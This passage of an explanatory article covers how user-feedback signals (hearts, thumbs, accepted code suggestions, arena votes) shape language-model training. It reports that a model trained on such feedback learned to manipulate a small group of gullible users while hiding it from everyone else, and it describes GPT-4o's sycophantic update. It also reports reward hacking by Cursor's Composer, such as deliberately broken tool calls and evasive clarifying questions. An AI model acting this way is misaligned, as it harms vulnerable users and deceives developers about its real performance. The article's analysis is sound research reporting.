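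The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting reward such answers, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into training helped little. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

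Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model but doesn't measure how often real people give it. Early trials with a different training method produced similar results, and the researchers attribute the results to the feedback rather than to KTO. They did not test pairwise comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

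On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The report does not include figures for the number of ratings, the weight of the new reward or the gain in approval.

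Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users. These trials track thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. They also report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to agree and to keep people talking.

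The two accounts differ on the cause. The journalists report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI blames a combination of changes that included memory and fresher data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and one of these was the March version that OpenAI restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had already made the model more flattering. But thumbs ratings may have influenced earlier versions too, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, describes them as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

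Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which lasted only a few days, but they make the 2% experiment harder to dismiss. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group far too small to affect an average thumbs-up rate. Neither OpenAI's statements nor Meta's paper includes a test of whether training on approval made a model treat vulnerable users differently.

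### Code suggestions that users accept or ignore

Cursor, which makes a code editor, published its method in September 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model runs more than 400 million times a day.

A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

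$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward stays silent below that threshold. The developer can set any other threshold by changing the two numbers. A model could not learn when to stay silent from pairwise comparisons between suggestions, because they have no zero point.

The method needs labels on suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that total accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have ignored.

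Jackson and colleagues report no harmful side effects for Tab, but a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious completions. Earlier research on code suggestions found that rewarding acceptance can lower their quality. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce this risk.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. A live test measured later and more demanding signs of success than a key press. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

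Composer still found ways around them. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Automatic checks have not removed such problems either. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, some scored by unit tests, and saw new kinds of reward hacking.

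### Votes between two answers

Some products and public websites collect comparisons instead, the best known being Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The last option adds an absolute judgement, which an ordinary comparison lacks. The paper argues that people's standards have risen. That would lower the acceptance rate of an unchanged model but wouldn't necessarily affect which of two answers wins.

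Visitors to model-comparison sites vote far more readily than Meta's users give hearts. The French government's arena, Compar:IA, had about 208,000 reactions to 641,000 conversation turns in its July 2026 data, roughly one for every three turns. People go there to compare models, so they may not resemble ordinary users. LMArena, now called Arena, reported just over 3 million votes from tens of millions of pairings, so most pairings there still drew no vote.

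An answer's style is clearly associated with whether it wins a vote. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 53%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. Bold text mattered much less when people voted after two or more exchanges, though people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop.

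Votes also vary with tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the tone of answers in Chatbot Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. This doesn't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, because better models may also be more cheerful. Meta apparently believed that a similar style would win votes. It entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place with expressive answers full of emoji, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public lacked this style. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

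Arenas try to correct for style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model as a separate influence on each vote. When LMSYS (2024), the group that founded Chatbot Arena, first did this, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026). It isn't clear that the adjustment makes the ranking more accurate. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, and the ranking's correlation with an independent capability index fell from 0.72 to 0.64 across 38 models. Clear structure may be part of what makes an answer good, in which case adjusting for it also removes some of the difference in quality between models.

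### Three causes that the cases mix

OpenAI's GPT-4o trials included side-by-side choices, and the employees' accounts suggest that users preferred the flattering answers, so the episode may not have been a failure of binary labels. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, guessed that people choose flattery when they compare two answers but find it unbearable when every answer contains it. If so, collecting comparisons instead of thumbs would not have prevented the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives this some support, since it found that preference models favored agreeable answers about as often as people did.

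The label format is only one of three possible causes, and another is who chooses to respond. Suppose that 2% of equally active users put hearts on 4% of their messages, while everyone else does so on 0.02%. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, as at Meta, and the 2% give about 80% of the hearts. If a warmer tone made this group give 35% more hearts and didn't affect anyone else's rate, the total would rise by about 28%, the gain Meta measured. Meta's results don't show whether anything like this happened.

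Cursor largely avoids this self-selection bias because everyone who sees a suggestion either accepts it or doesn't. But it gets no feedback on suggestions the model decides not to show. Researchers can remove self-selection by asking everyone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), all participants who had talked to either an ordinary or a more flattering chatbot had to say whether they wanted the same one again. For a random 1% of them, one such choice took effect.

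Even if everyone responded, immediate approval might not match the user's interest. A person told that their bad business idea is brilliant may sincerely give a thumbs up. After the April update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) then described return visits as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are a doubtful remedy, though, because the withdrawn version had reportedly increased them. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better test, but few conversations produce anything a company can check so easily.

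| Feedback | Format | Who responds | What approval reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts at Meta | Heart or no heart on one answer | Users who react, on about 0.1% of messages | Warmth, often at the end of a conversation |
| Thumbs at OpenAI | Up or down on one answer | Users who choose to click | Satisfaction at the time |
| Cursor Tab | Accept or reject one suggestion | Everyone who sees a suggestion | Whether the code fits the next step |
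| Arena votes | Choice between two answers | Visitors who choose to vote | Which answer looks better on reading |

No two rows differ only in feedback format, so differences between their results can't be attributed to format. Comparing results within one company doesn't isolate the effect of format either. OpenAI changed several things in one update, and Cursor reports no version trained on comparisons. Meta used both hearts and comparisons, but the hearts came from ordinary users and the comparisons from experts following guidelines, and the two usually covered different prompts.

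Han and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a controlled test, an offline experiment, before training on hearts. They worried that a user's reaction might concern an earlier part of the conversation, a problem that paired comparisons avoid because both answers follow the same conversation. Using Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, they trained one reward model on the pairs and another on one randomly chosen answer from each pair, labeled accepted or rejected. The second model was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences, and the gap shrank with more data. But, as in the main tests of KTO, the labels came from people who had compared two answers.

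A company could isolate the effect of feedback format by randomly choosing which users to ask for a thumbs up or down and which to ask for a comparison. It would have to ask everyone it selected, and check some days later whether the model's answers had helped.
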